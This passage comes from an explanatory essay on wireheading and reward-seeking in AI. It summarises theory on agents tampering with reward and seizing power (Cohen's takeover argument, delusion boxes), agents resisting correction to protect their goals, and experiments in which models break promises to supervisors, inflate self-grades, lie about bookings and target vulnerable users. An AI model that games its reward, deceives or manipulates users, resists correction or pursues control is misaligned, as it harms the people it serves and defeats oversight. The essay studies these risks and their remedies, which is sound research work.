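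The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see, so they lose sight of their real surroundings, but the reward-seeker changes only its reward and still sees everything else. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a drug user who can still reason and take in information.

This matters in the second half of their paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simple special case, a reward-seeker with a delusion box has the same best strategy as an agent that values only its own survival. The reward-seeker gets the maximum reward as long as its code is intact, so all it has left to do is protect that code. Unlike Eurisko, which became harmless when it found a way to score well by doing nothing, this agent would be idle only while nothing threatened it. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "arguments" rather than strict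 proofs.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built a small demonstration that runs in a web browser. An agent that approximates AIXI explores a maze on a square grid, looking for a tile that dispenses rewards. Another tile lets it modify itself so that everything it observes brings the maximum reward. The agent plans only six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser normally until the self-modification tile comes within that range, then heads straight for that tile and afterwards stops doing anything useful. The agent could evidently predict the tile's effect before reaching it, so the demonstration shows what such an agent does when it has an opportunity to modify itself, but not how it would discover one.

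Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI. Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that their argument holds only under certain conditions. For example, the agent may lose its reason to avoid the box if the box can generate truly random observations. Aslanides found a similar weakness in two agents that look for unpredictable inputs. When they came across a source of noise, they fixated on it and stopped exploring. An agent that values only knowledge also has no concern for people, and could learn by experimenting on them.

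### Two explanations of the same rewards

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already learned about the box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a capable agent would learn on its own that it can tamper with its reward. Cohen explains the argument at length in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

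Suppose an operator watches an agent work and types a number from 0 to 1 for how satisfied she is. The agent has to work out what its rewards depend on. It could model the reward as the operator's satisfaction or as the number recorded at the keyboard, and both models fit its experience equally well as long as she types honestly.

Cohen and Hutter, writing in The Decoder, use the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is and a camera that reads the display. The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the display or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the display shows 0.3, the paper shows 1 and the agent gets a reward of 1, the reward can't be the number on the display. The experiment will always come out this way, because the reward depends on what the camera sees.

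A rational agent will run the experiment if doing so loses little enough reward. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step, 1,000 steps remain, and controlling the record would bring 1 per step. Discovering that the record is what counts would then be worth about 300 in extra reward. If the experiment loses at most one step's reward, or 0.7, it is worth running as long as the agent gives the record model at least about a 0.2% chance of being true.

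Once the agent knows the answer, it has a reason to control the record permanently. If it simply seized the keyboard, people would notice and switch it off. Cohen argues that its best plan is to gain enough power that nobody can interfere, and then to keep making its control more secure. If the agent can raise its chance of a million years of perfect reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, it will, because it has no other use for the resources. The Decoder article concludes that people would be competing with the agent for every joule of usable energy.

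A reward maximiser has little reason to keep its operator happy, whether with drugs or by other means. The operator is one more thing that could go wrong between the world and the record of its reward, so an agent that can change the record directly does best to bypass her. Drugging or manipulating her makes sense only when she is easier to reach than the keyboard used to enter the reward. That may often be true of a system that can talk to its users but can't access its own servers.

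### Where the argument could fail

Cohen lists six assumptions, and the argument needs all of them.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A system for a narrow task can do well without reasoning about this |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | Designers can build agents that don't, and Cohen has designed one |
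| It doesn't start out strongly biased towards the satisfaction model | A chess program should be, since "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than any model that includes the computer it runs on |
| Experiments are cheap | They aren't for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some course of action open to it would give it secure control of its reward | There may be none if it can only show text to someone in a sealed room |
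| It would beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | Its opponents may include other advanced AIs |

Designers can probably do most about the agent's starting bias. One of Cohen's interviewers suggested showing the agent slips of paper during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that a slightly longer model, in which the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button, would also fit the new data. Enough such complications might still make the record model too complicated for the agent to give it much weight, and he would like people to test this. An agent that starts with a good grasp of human concepts may also find the satisfaction model more natural, but it would also know a lot about keyboards, which could make the record model seem natural too.

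A short planning horizon is the simplest remedy. An agent that cares only about the next hour's reward can hardly take over the world in that time. Cohen warns that the agent might be able to extend the hour by breaking the clock that ends it. He also suggests putting the agent and its operator in a sealed room and having the agent care only about rewards it receives before the door opens. It might still manipulate the operator into giving high rewards, but it would gain nothing from a plan that continues outside the room.

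Cohen is less convincing about rival AIs. He expects that a very advanced agent could win over any AIs guarding it by offering to fix their rewards at the maximum too. This works only if the guards are also reward maximisers, since an AI that cares about something else might refuse.

Cohen thinks the bad outcome is likely in practice. But if each of the six assumptions had an independent 80% chance of being true, all six would be true only about a quarter of the time. The chances aren't really independent, since greater capability makes several of the assumptions more likely at once.

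### Judging the future by present goals

Changing the agent's goal removes much of the problem. Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent score possible futures with its current reward function. Daniel Dewey and other researchers discussed the method in 2011.

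Let S_t be the state of the world at step t, and Θ_t the reward function installed at that step. An ordinary reward maximiser at step k tries to increase

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m).

The revised agent tries to increase

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k).

The only change is that every term now uses Θ_k, the present reward function. The agent cannot affect Θ_k because it already existed when the agent chose its action. Everitt and colleagues analyse the difference with causal diagrams, in which an agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its score.

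```
Ordinary reward maximiser
  action → later state of the world → score
  action → later reward function    → score

Agent that uses its present reward function
  action → later state of the world → score
  action → later reward function      (no arrow to the score)
```

In the second diagram, the agent doesn't raise its score by installing a reward function that always gives the maximum. If the agent currently values diamonds, a future in which it values everything but collects no diamonds scores zero.

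But the later reward function also guides the agent's later actions, which affect the world. If the agent takes this into account, it has a reason to keep its reward function unchanged. Omohundro had argued that agents would protect their goals for this reason. Such an agent won't tamper with its reward function, but it will also resist people's attempts to correct it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can get the function corrected by visiting the user, or change it directly by stepping on certain tiles.

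| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Changes the reward function to favour both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and plans as if it would never change | Neither avoids the user nor tampers, and ends up collecting diamonds |

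The last agent does what the designers want because it makes a deliberate error about its own future. The result also depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice. For example, if other people can read the agent's reward function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

An agent may feed its reward function false input without altering the function. If the function gives reward for diamonds in a camera image, a photograph of diamonds over the lens will produce that reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a gap between the observed reward, which the photograph raises, and an inner reward that depends on the true state of the world.

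The knowledge-seeker's goal is very specialised, and Hibbard wanted a solution that would work for many kinds of agent. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he proposed that an agent should score its internal model of the world instead of its raw observations. Parents who watch a baby monitor do something similar. If they taped a photograph of a sleeping baby over the lens, it wouldn't comfort them, because they care about the baby and know that the photograph doesn't show how the baby is now.

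The agent then needs an accurate model. Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this need is not a special weakness, because an agent with a bad model will have simpler and worse accidents. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. Everitt and colleagues object that Hibbard shows only how the method works in particular cases.

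### Would a clever agent avoid wireheading?

In an essay, Brian Tomasik (2014) argues that wireheading may be rare for reasons like these. Simple agents are mostly too stupid to discover how to wirehead, although they may get stuck by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. Sophisticated agents with goals about the outside world would understand how to do it, but would also foresee that they would then stop pursuing those goals. That would be a disaster by their present values, so they would take great care to avoid it. Tomasik calls the argument speculative and says he has heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves.

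Tomasik suggests that the difference depends on whether the agent evaluates an action before or after the action changes its goal. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker approves of the delusion box without ever changing its goal. It judges the box by its current values, and its goal was always to receive high rewards. Their goal-seeker also has a fixed goal, but that goal refers to observations, so faked observations satisfy it. To be safe from wireheading itself, an agent has to judge the future by its present goal, and that goal has to be about the world rather than a signal.

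Tomasik doesn't claim that such an agent would be safe for people. Its goal may still be wrong, and it would protect a wrong goal as carefully as a right one.

### Why the person is still at risk

An agent whose goal is its operator's satisfaction could still take control of her, even if it judges the future by its present goals and has an accurate model of the world. Her satisfaction is a fact about the world, so the agent can act to change it like any other.

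```
action → operator's brain → operator's satisfaction → score
```

If an agent scores outcomes with its present reward function, changing the later reward function no longer affects the score. Drugging the operator still does, because it changes the world in a way that the present reward function rewards. An agent that accepted the satisfaction model in Cohen's argument would have the same reason to drug the operator, even if it never thought of seizing the keyboard. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says that maximising a person's reported satisfaction would at least require a pretty good world. That is probably true while the person stays the same, but Hibbard withdrew his own proposal in 2012 because an AI could change the person instead.

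The incentive disappears only if the goal refers to what the operator wants in a way that the agent can't alter by what it does to her. In one of two designs that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent treats her feedback as evidence about a fixed set of wishes. Praise from a drugged operator doesn't change those wishes, so the agent gains nothing by drugging her to get it, provided it knows that such praise is unreliable. Designers have to supply that knowledge, because the common assumption that people pursue what they want more or less rationally doesn't cover people whom the agent has tampered with.

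In the other design, the agent predicts what feedback the operator would have given if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as going to her and waiting for instructions. It then acts in the real world according to that hypothetical feedback. A chatbot that followed this rule might predict that its users, left alone, would give one star to a plan to drug them, and it would disregard the five-star ratings they would give after being drugged.

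Both designs give the agent a reason to learn more about what people want. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might forcibly interrogate the user. Both can also require a lot of computation, and the hypothetical version works only if the agent can accurately predict how people would have responded.

### Pessimistic agents

Cohen's own proposal keeps the reward but changes how the agent handles uncertainty. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps only its most probable models of the world, just enough to cover a fixed share β of its belief, for example 95%. It chooses the plan with the best result in the worst of those models. The agent may let a human mentor choose instead when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that plan's worst case, or when every plan has a worst case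 of zero.

Suppose a reward maximiser has 1,000 steps left and considers the satisfaction model and the record model equally likely. These figures are invented and do not account for the risk of shutdown.

| Plan | Total if satisfaction counts | Total if the record counts | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working honestly | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Seize the record at once | 100 | 1,000 | 550 | 100 |
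| Run the experiment, then decide | 699 | 1,000 | 850 | 699 |

An ordinary reward maximiser judges each plan by its average reward, so it runs the experiment. The pessimist keeps working because it judges each plan by its worst case, in which the experiment annoys the operator and gains nothing. But it prefers working by only a very small margin, and if the experiment had no downside, the two plans would tie.

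The main safety theorem of Cohen and Hutter doesn't depend on this margin. Take any kind of event that has never happened in the agent's history, such as the agent seizing the keyboard. Among the agent's models is one that agrees with the true model until that event and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience can't refute it, because the event hasn't happened. If β is high enough, the agent has to take this gloomy model into account, so causing the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that it ever causes such an event without the mentor is at most

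(1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability it gave the gloomy model at the start. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 99.999999%.

The theorem is attractive because designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it, as long as recognising it isn't too complex for the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter also prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor and asks for help less and less. If the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a coin, and heads earns twice as much, the agent can earn more than the mentor by learning to favour heads.

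The protection covers only unprecedented events. If the mentor is a doctor who sedates patients, sedating one more patient has a precedent, but sedating the whole population doesn't. The agent also needs far more computation than any real computer can provide, unless its models are very simple. Cohen and Hutter call the application to wireheading an informal argument and advise readers to take its worrying half more seriously than its reassuring half.

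In the interview, Cohen praises a related practical method called RAMBO, by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes. It trains one neural network to earn reward and another to model the world as unfavourably as the data allow. Cohen thinks a much larger version could plausibly be safe and superhuman. But he would prefer that nobody build advanced reward maximisers, even pessimistic ones, and that developers stick to systems that imitate people.

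## Do trained systems pursue reward itself?

Cohen's argument is about an agent that already aims at reward. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, argued that training a capable system with reward doesn't necessarily produce such an agent. Many writers have assumed that it does, and Turner said he had made the same mistake.

### What reward does to a system

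Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or the habit of reaching for a wallet at the till. Few of these were about reward, so the person becomes keener on pizza and friends. Someone who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might become keener on reward itself. Turner accepts that people can come to care about reward this way, but thinks their values could also develop in many other ways.

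The word "reward" suggests something pleasant that anyone would want, so Turner proposes calling it a "cognition-updater" instead. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of noticing trash and picking it up. Later the robot works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would only make it more likely to press the button again, and its training has given it no reason to want that. A robot that cares about tidying may even have a reason not to press it, because, like the sophisticated agents in Tomasik's essay, it can foresee that it would tidy less after learning to press buttons.

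This seems to conflict with theorems that certain learning algorithms always end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the theorems depend on conditions that don't hold in the real world. If they applied to people, and cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, everyone would eventually travel there to take it. But people who have never tried cocaine haven't had their brains rewarded for it. A real system can't try every action either, since some would destroy it, so it may never try wireheading and never learn to seek it. Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, made the same point about ice cream.

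One objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness and didn't produce people who want genetic fitness above all. Training also selects just as strongly for an interest in anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours an interest in the goal, in red things and in reward.

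The conclusion is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He expects intelligent agents, like many people, to have some weaker interest in reward. A 2023 note limits the argument to training methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which directly make rewarded actions more likely. Turner also wrote that he hadn't yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, which turned out to be the most important gap.

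### Why reward-seeking could spread anyway

A trained system is reward-seeking if it chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded. Turner's robot learns about trash long before it learns about the button, so it already has other motives by the time it could think about reward. A language model, however, learns about reward, graders and cheating in pretraining, along with the human concepts Carlsmith discussed. If thinking about what its grader will reward leads to a good score, training strengthens that thinking by the same process Turner describes. Turner has since accepted this.

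Such thoughts may also have an advantage over more specialised habits, because they are useful in every task. Suppose a model has one special habit for each environment it trains in. It also has a general habit, a hundred times weaker, of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Each training episode strengthens every habit that works in it by 10%. After 60 episodes in a single environment, both habits have grown by the same factor, so the general one is still a hundred times weaker. If the developers spread the 60 episodes evenly over 20 environments, each special habit grows by only a third, while the general habit grows about 300-fold and ends up more than twice as strong as any of them. (These figures are invented.)

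*Physics of RL*, an essay that analyses a mathematical toy model, similarly finds that varied enough training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring how training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The team also tested the framework on real training runs. However, the framework describes the pressure on a trait, and whether reward-seeking becomes dominant also depends on the strategies it competes with.

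One rival to reward-seeking is the motive developers hope for, doing what they intend. This motive also scores well in nearly every environment, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes, as in the ten conversations out of 1,000 where flattery got the best rating. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning. A system that secretly wanted something else would have to work out each time that scoring well serves that goal. The same source warns that several related motives share this simplicity, so evidence that a model tries to score well may not reveal which one it has.

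Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, expects trouble even from a system that doesn't pursue reward itself. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026), he argues that AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. In the second kind of system, he argues, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make the human's happiness as probable as possible, which suggests "forcibly drugging the human", and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

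The lying example is more convincing. A grader can only punish lies it detects, so training rewards undetected ones. The drugging example also assumes that the system's idea of happiness includes drugged people.

Byrnes thinks today's language models are fairly mild because nearly all their abilities come from imitation. But he doesn't expect imitation alone to produce superintelligence. He asks what would happen if millions of language models spent the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box and had to invent new sciences, as humanity did. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that the choice would have to depend on the ideas' consequences. Over the centuries, selecting ideas this way would dilute what the models had learned from people.

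A commenter on the post objected that a system built on human imitation might learn to plan ahead and keep humanlike goals. They also pointed out that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which makes it less certain that abilities come mostly from imitation. If so, the pressures Byrnes fears may already affect language models, and researchers can look for them by comparing a model with earlier versions of itself.

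### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had saved at several stages of a reinforcement learning run aimed only at capabilities, without safety training. A model can behave well because it cares about its developers' intentions or because it cares about its score, so the team changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

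The researchers taught the model the grader's preferences by training it on thousands of invented memos, news articles, academic papers and blog posts. Stating the preferences in the prompt wouldn't have worked, because models often recognise this as a test and do what they think the tester wants. In one set of documents, the automated grader gives higher scores to code with list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the users preferred, never how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't imitate an example.

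Both parties had to appear because of a problem in early trials, where the documents covered only one. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that a fictional EU law required list comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and used them. A model that learns only what the grader likes might similarly infer that users like it too. With the two in conflict, the measure of reward-seeking is

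gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f),

where R is the share of the model's answers that have feature f. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap.

The team measured this for three matters of coding style across 14 sets of coding tasks, with OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law as alternatives to users. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the training run, more strongly in some sets of tasks than in others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed little, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to anyone with a preference.

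In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other set swapped the two goals.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
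|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

After learning that the grader rewarded finishing, the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, and only the opposite belief made it honest. The early version broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents, probably because reading so much about honesty had brought the subject to mind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's own summary, reports that the late version was also much more sensitive than the early one in a second test, where the model suffered bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

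The measure passed two checks. In the first, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every copy sided with the party it had been trained to please. In the second, they tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which was consistent with Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

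This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model act on its expectations about what will be rewarded. But the gap doesn't show why the model sides with the grader. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. The tests mainly covered coding, where reward-seeking is probably strongest, and the documents about different parties may have differed in ways nobody noticed. Safety training might reduce the effect, or might only teach the model that graders reward good behaviour.

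The effect may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking, or the o3 result may depend on some peculiarity of OpenAI's training.

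Other companies' models provide some support for the o3 result. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, so the representation was affecting its behaviour. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely taking shortcuts to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into their code, though they are still somewhat incoherent in doing so.

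### Models that grade themselves

The o3 experiments varied what the model believed about a grader it couldn't control. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models control of the grade itself. They used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks, which were to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions:

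- **Control.** The reward was an outside measure of how good the answer was.
- **Honest.** The model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward.
- **Self-grade.** The model's own grade was the reward.

A reward maximiser in the self-grade condition would give itself the top grade every time, whatever the quality of its answer.

When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward soon rose to about 0.95, while the summaries' measured quality stayed near 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average quality. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. It was still about 0.55 when the grade had no effect, because the models were overconfident, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. On film reviews,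 inflation was about 0.20 with control over the reward and close to zero or negative without it. Mistral still got 75% of its sums right in the self-grade condition while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task while cheating on the grade.

Africa and Ting call this wireheading, which is accurate in the sense that the models earned reward through the mechanism that reports it. But the experiment doesn't show that the models wanted reward, because a habit of writing high numbers is enough to explain the result. Every answer had to include a grade, so the models were bound to give some high grades early on, and the training method, REINFORCE, made whatever had earned reward more likely. Turner's essay allows for this case, in which an agent presses the reward button by accident early in training and learns to press it again. He advised keeping the button out of reach until the agent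 understands what pressing it would do.

### Agents that can satisfy their own needs

Some researchers hope to make tampering less attractive by limiting how much reward it can bring. An agent that can collect only a little reward should have little reason to give up its task for more. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with small agents in a grid world. In the main task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps.

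Besides the reward for reaching the goal, the agent has three needs, which are to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and can grow with time. The agent's total drive is

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

which is 0.75 at the start. At every step the agent receives a reward equal to the fall in D, or a penalty equal to its rise. Over a whole episode these amounts add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. D can't be negative, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from the needs.

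Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that instantly sets all three needs to zero. The agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, which also involved a key and a locked door, adding the action reduced the successful runs from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, a perfect planner could have earned at least 1.46 by using the tampering action once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7. They neglected their task and scored worse, unlike agents in the formal models of tampering, which neglect the task because doing so raises their score.

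The agents' choices were close to random, and they didn't consistently choose to tamper. An agent that picked among its seven actions at random would tamper on about 14% of steps, and in two of the four settings the trained agents did so on only 6% and 10%. Metoyer therefore concludes that the agents failed to learn the task, which he considers a safer description than saying they learned to tamper. He suggests, without having tested it, that random behaviour already collects nearly all the available satisfaction because one action in seven satisfies every need. The rare reward for reaching the goal would then have little influence on what the agent learns.

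A small penalty for tampering made a large difference. With a penalty of 0.01 for each act of tampering, 3 of 20 runs solved the main task, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. When the agents had no needs and got reward only for the goal, 11 of 20 runs solved it. A satisfaction signal that the agent could tamper with was therefore worse than no signal, although the same signal helped when the agent couldn't tamper with it. The experiments used one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout, so more random exploration or a larger network might change the result.

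### How much of Turner's argument survives

The first half of Turner's argument, that training with reward doesn't by itself create a desire for reward, has held up well. The small models and grid-world agents were trained with REINFORCE and PPO, the two methods the essay names. They did badly but showed no sign of wanting reward. Access to the reward was enough to spoil their training. Developers therefore have good reason to keep a system from controlling its own reward, whether or not they expect it to want reward.

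In the other half, a forecast, Turner wrote that "wireheading was never a high-probability problem" for agents trained by reinforcement learning, unless someone could explain how thoughts about reward would become a main motive. We now have the beginning of such an explanation, because language models know about graders before reinforcement learning starts, and the late version of o3 acted on what it believed about them. We can no longer safely assume that reward will be only a weak, secondary motive in systems like these.

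But these tests don't show that o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task, which is the kind of choice Turner had in mind. But giving up also kept the model's promise, so it may not have acted for the reward alone. The model had no such second reason in another example, where a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number and a stray block of data in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often models make such choices.

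Seeking a grader's approval is also very different from preferring substitute people. The grader in the o3 experiments was a program, and the model tried to meet its existing standards. A model that preferred substitutes would change the grader or replace it with one whose standards were easier to meet, and the tests gave the model no opportunity to do either. The worry about drugged or simulated people applies only to a system whose rewards depend on human judgement, as when developers train on users' ratings, and which finds it easier to change the people than to help them.

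## What do systems trained on human approval do to people?

Developers have already trained chatbots on users' reactions, so there is some direct evidence of what happens when the proxy is a person's approval. The evidence comes from experiments with simulated users and from products used by millions of people.

### Thumbs up for bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A copy of the same model played most of these users. The training covered four kinds of conversation, with 28 scenarios and about 128,000 different openings.

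| Conversation | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot can see this | Say the booking worked, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | Leave out the harms, so that more users try it |
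| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round, the model talked to the simulated users for one or two exchanges, they rated it, and it was trained on the ratings before the next round. Nobody showed the model how to deceive people, so it had to find better-rated answers by chance, and many of these went against its safety training. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

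Part of the set-up rewarded bad behaviour more than real life probably would. In the advice conversations, simulated users who tried something harmful had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic. The booking conversations are more plausible, since a real customer who can't see the error message might thank a chatbot for a ticket that doesn't exist.

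### Picking out the vulnerable users

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. One group gave good ratings to sensible advice, and the other, which they call "gameable", gave good ratings to encouragement. The model saw background notes about each user, which implied that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

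Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else proper advice. It also learned to target them when the notes didn't describe them as gullible.

A majority of users who reward sensible advice doesn't protect the rest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up only for encouragement and the other 980 only for sensible advice. A model that gives everyone sensible advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets all 1,000. Training therefore favours using any clue that separates the groups, however small the minority is. This takes only a habit, not a desire for approval, as with the models that graded themselves.

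This kind of harm is also hard to detect. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what pleases them) and toxic language, and their harmful models often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores didn't change at all.

They also had one of the models write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and it often seemed willing to manipulate people for their own benefit. Training had not used written reasoning, so the model hadn't learned these justifications directly. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but these results suggest that a developer who looks only for openly malicious plans will miss most of the problem.

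### Two remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have concluded the problem was solved.

The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the trained model from lying about tickets, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline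 examples that had passed.

Under both remedies, the model was still trained to maximise users' ratings, so it learned to get round the filter, much as Arbital's cauldron-filling AI gets round each new restriction.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated. The models were also small by today's standards, and a larger model might resist this training better or exploit users more skilfully. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and others from the same period, in which models trained on feedback from human evaluators came to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. Since then, two companies have described what happened when they trained much larger models on the reactions of real users.

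### Meta's chatbot says goodbye

Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

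| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell. The 28% increase in hearts is large in relative terms but adds only about 28 per 100,000 messages.

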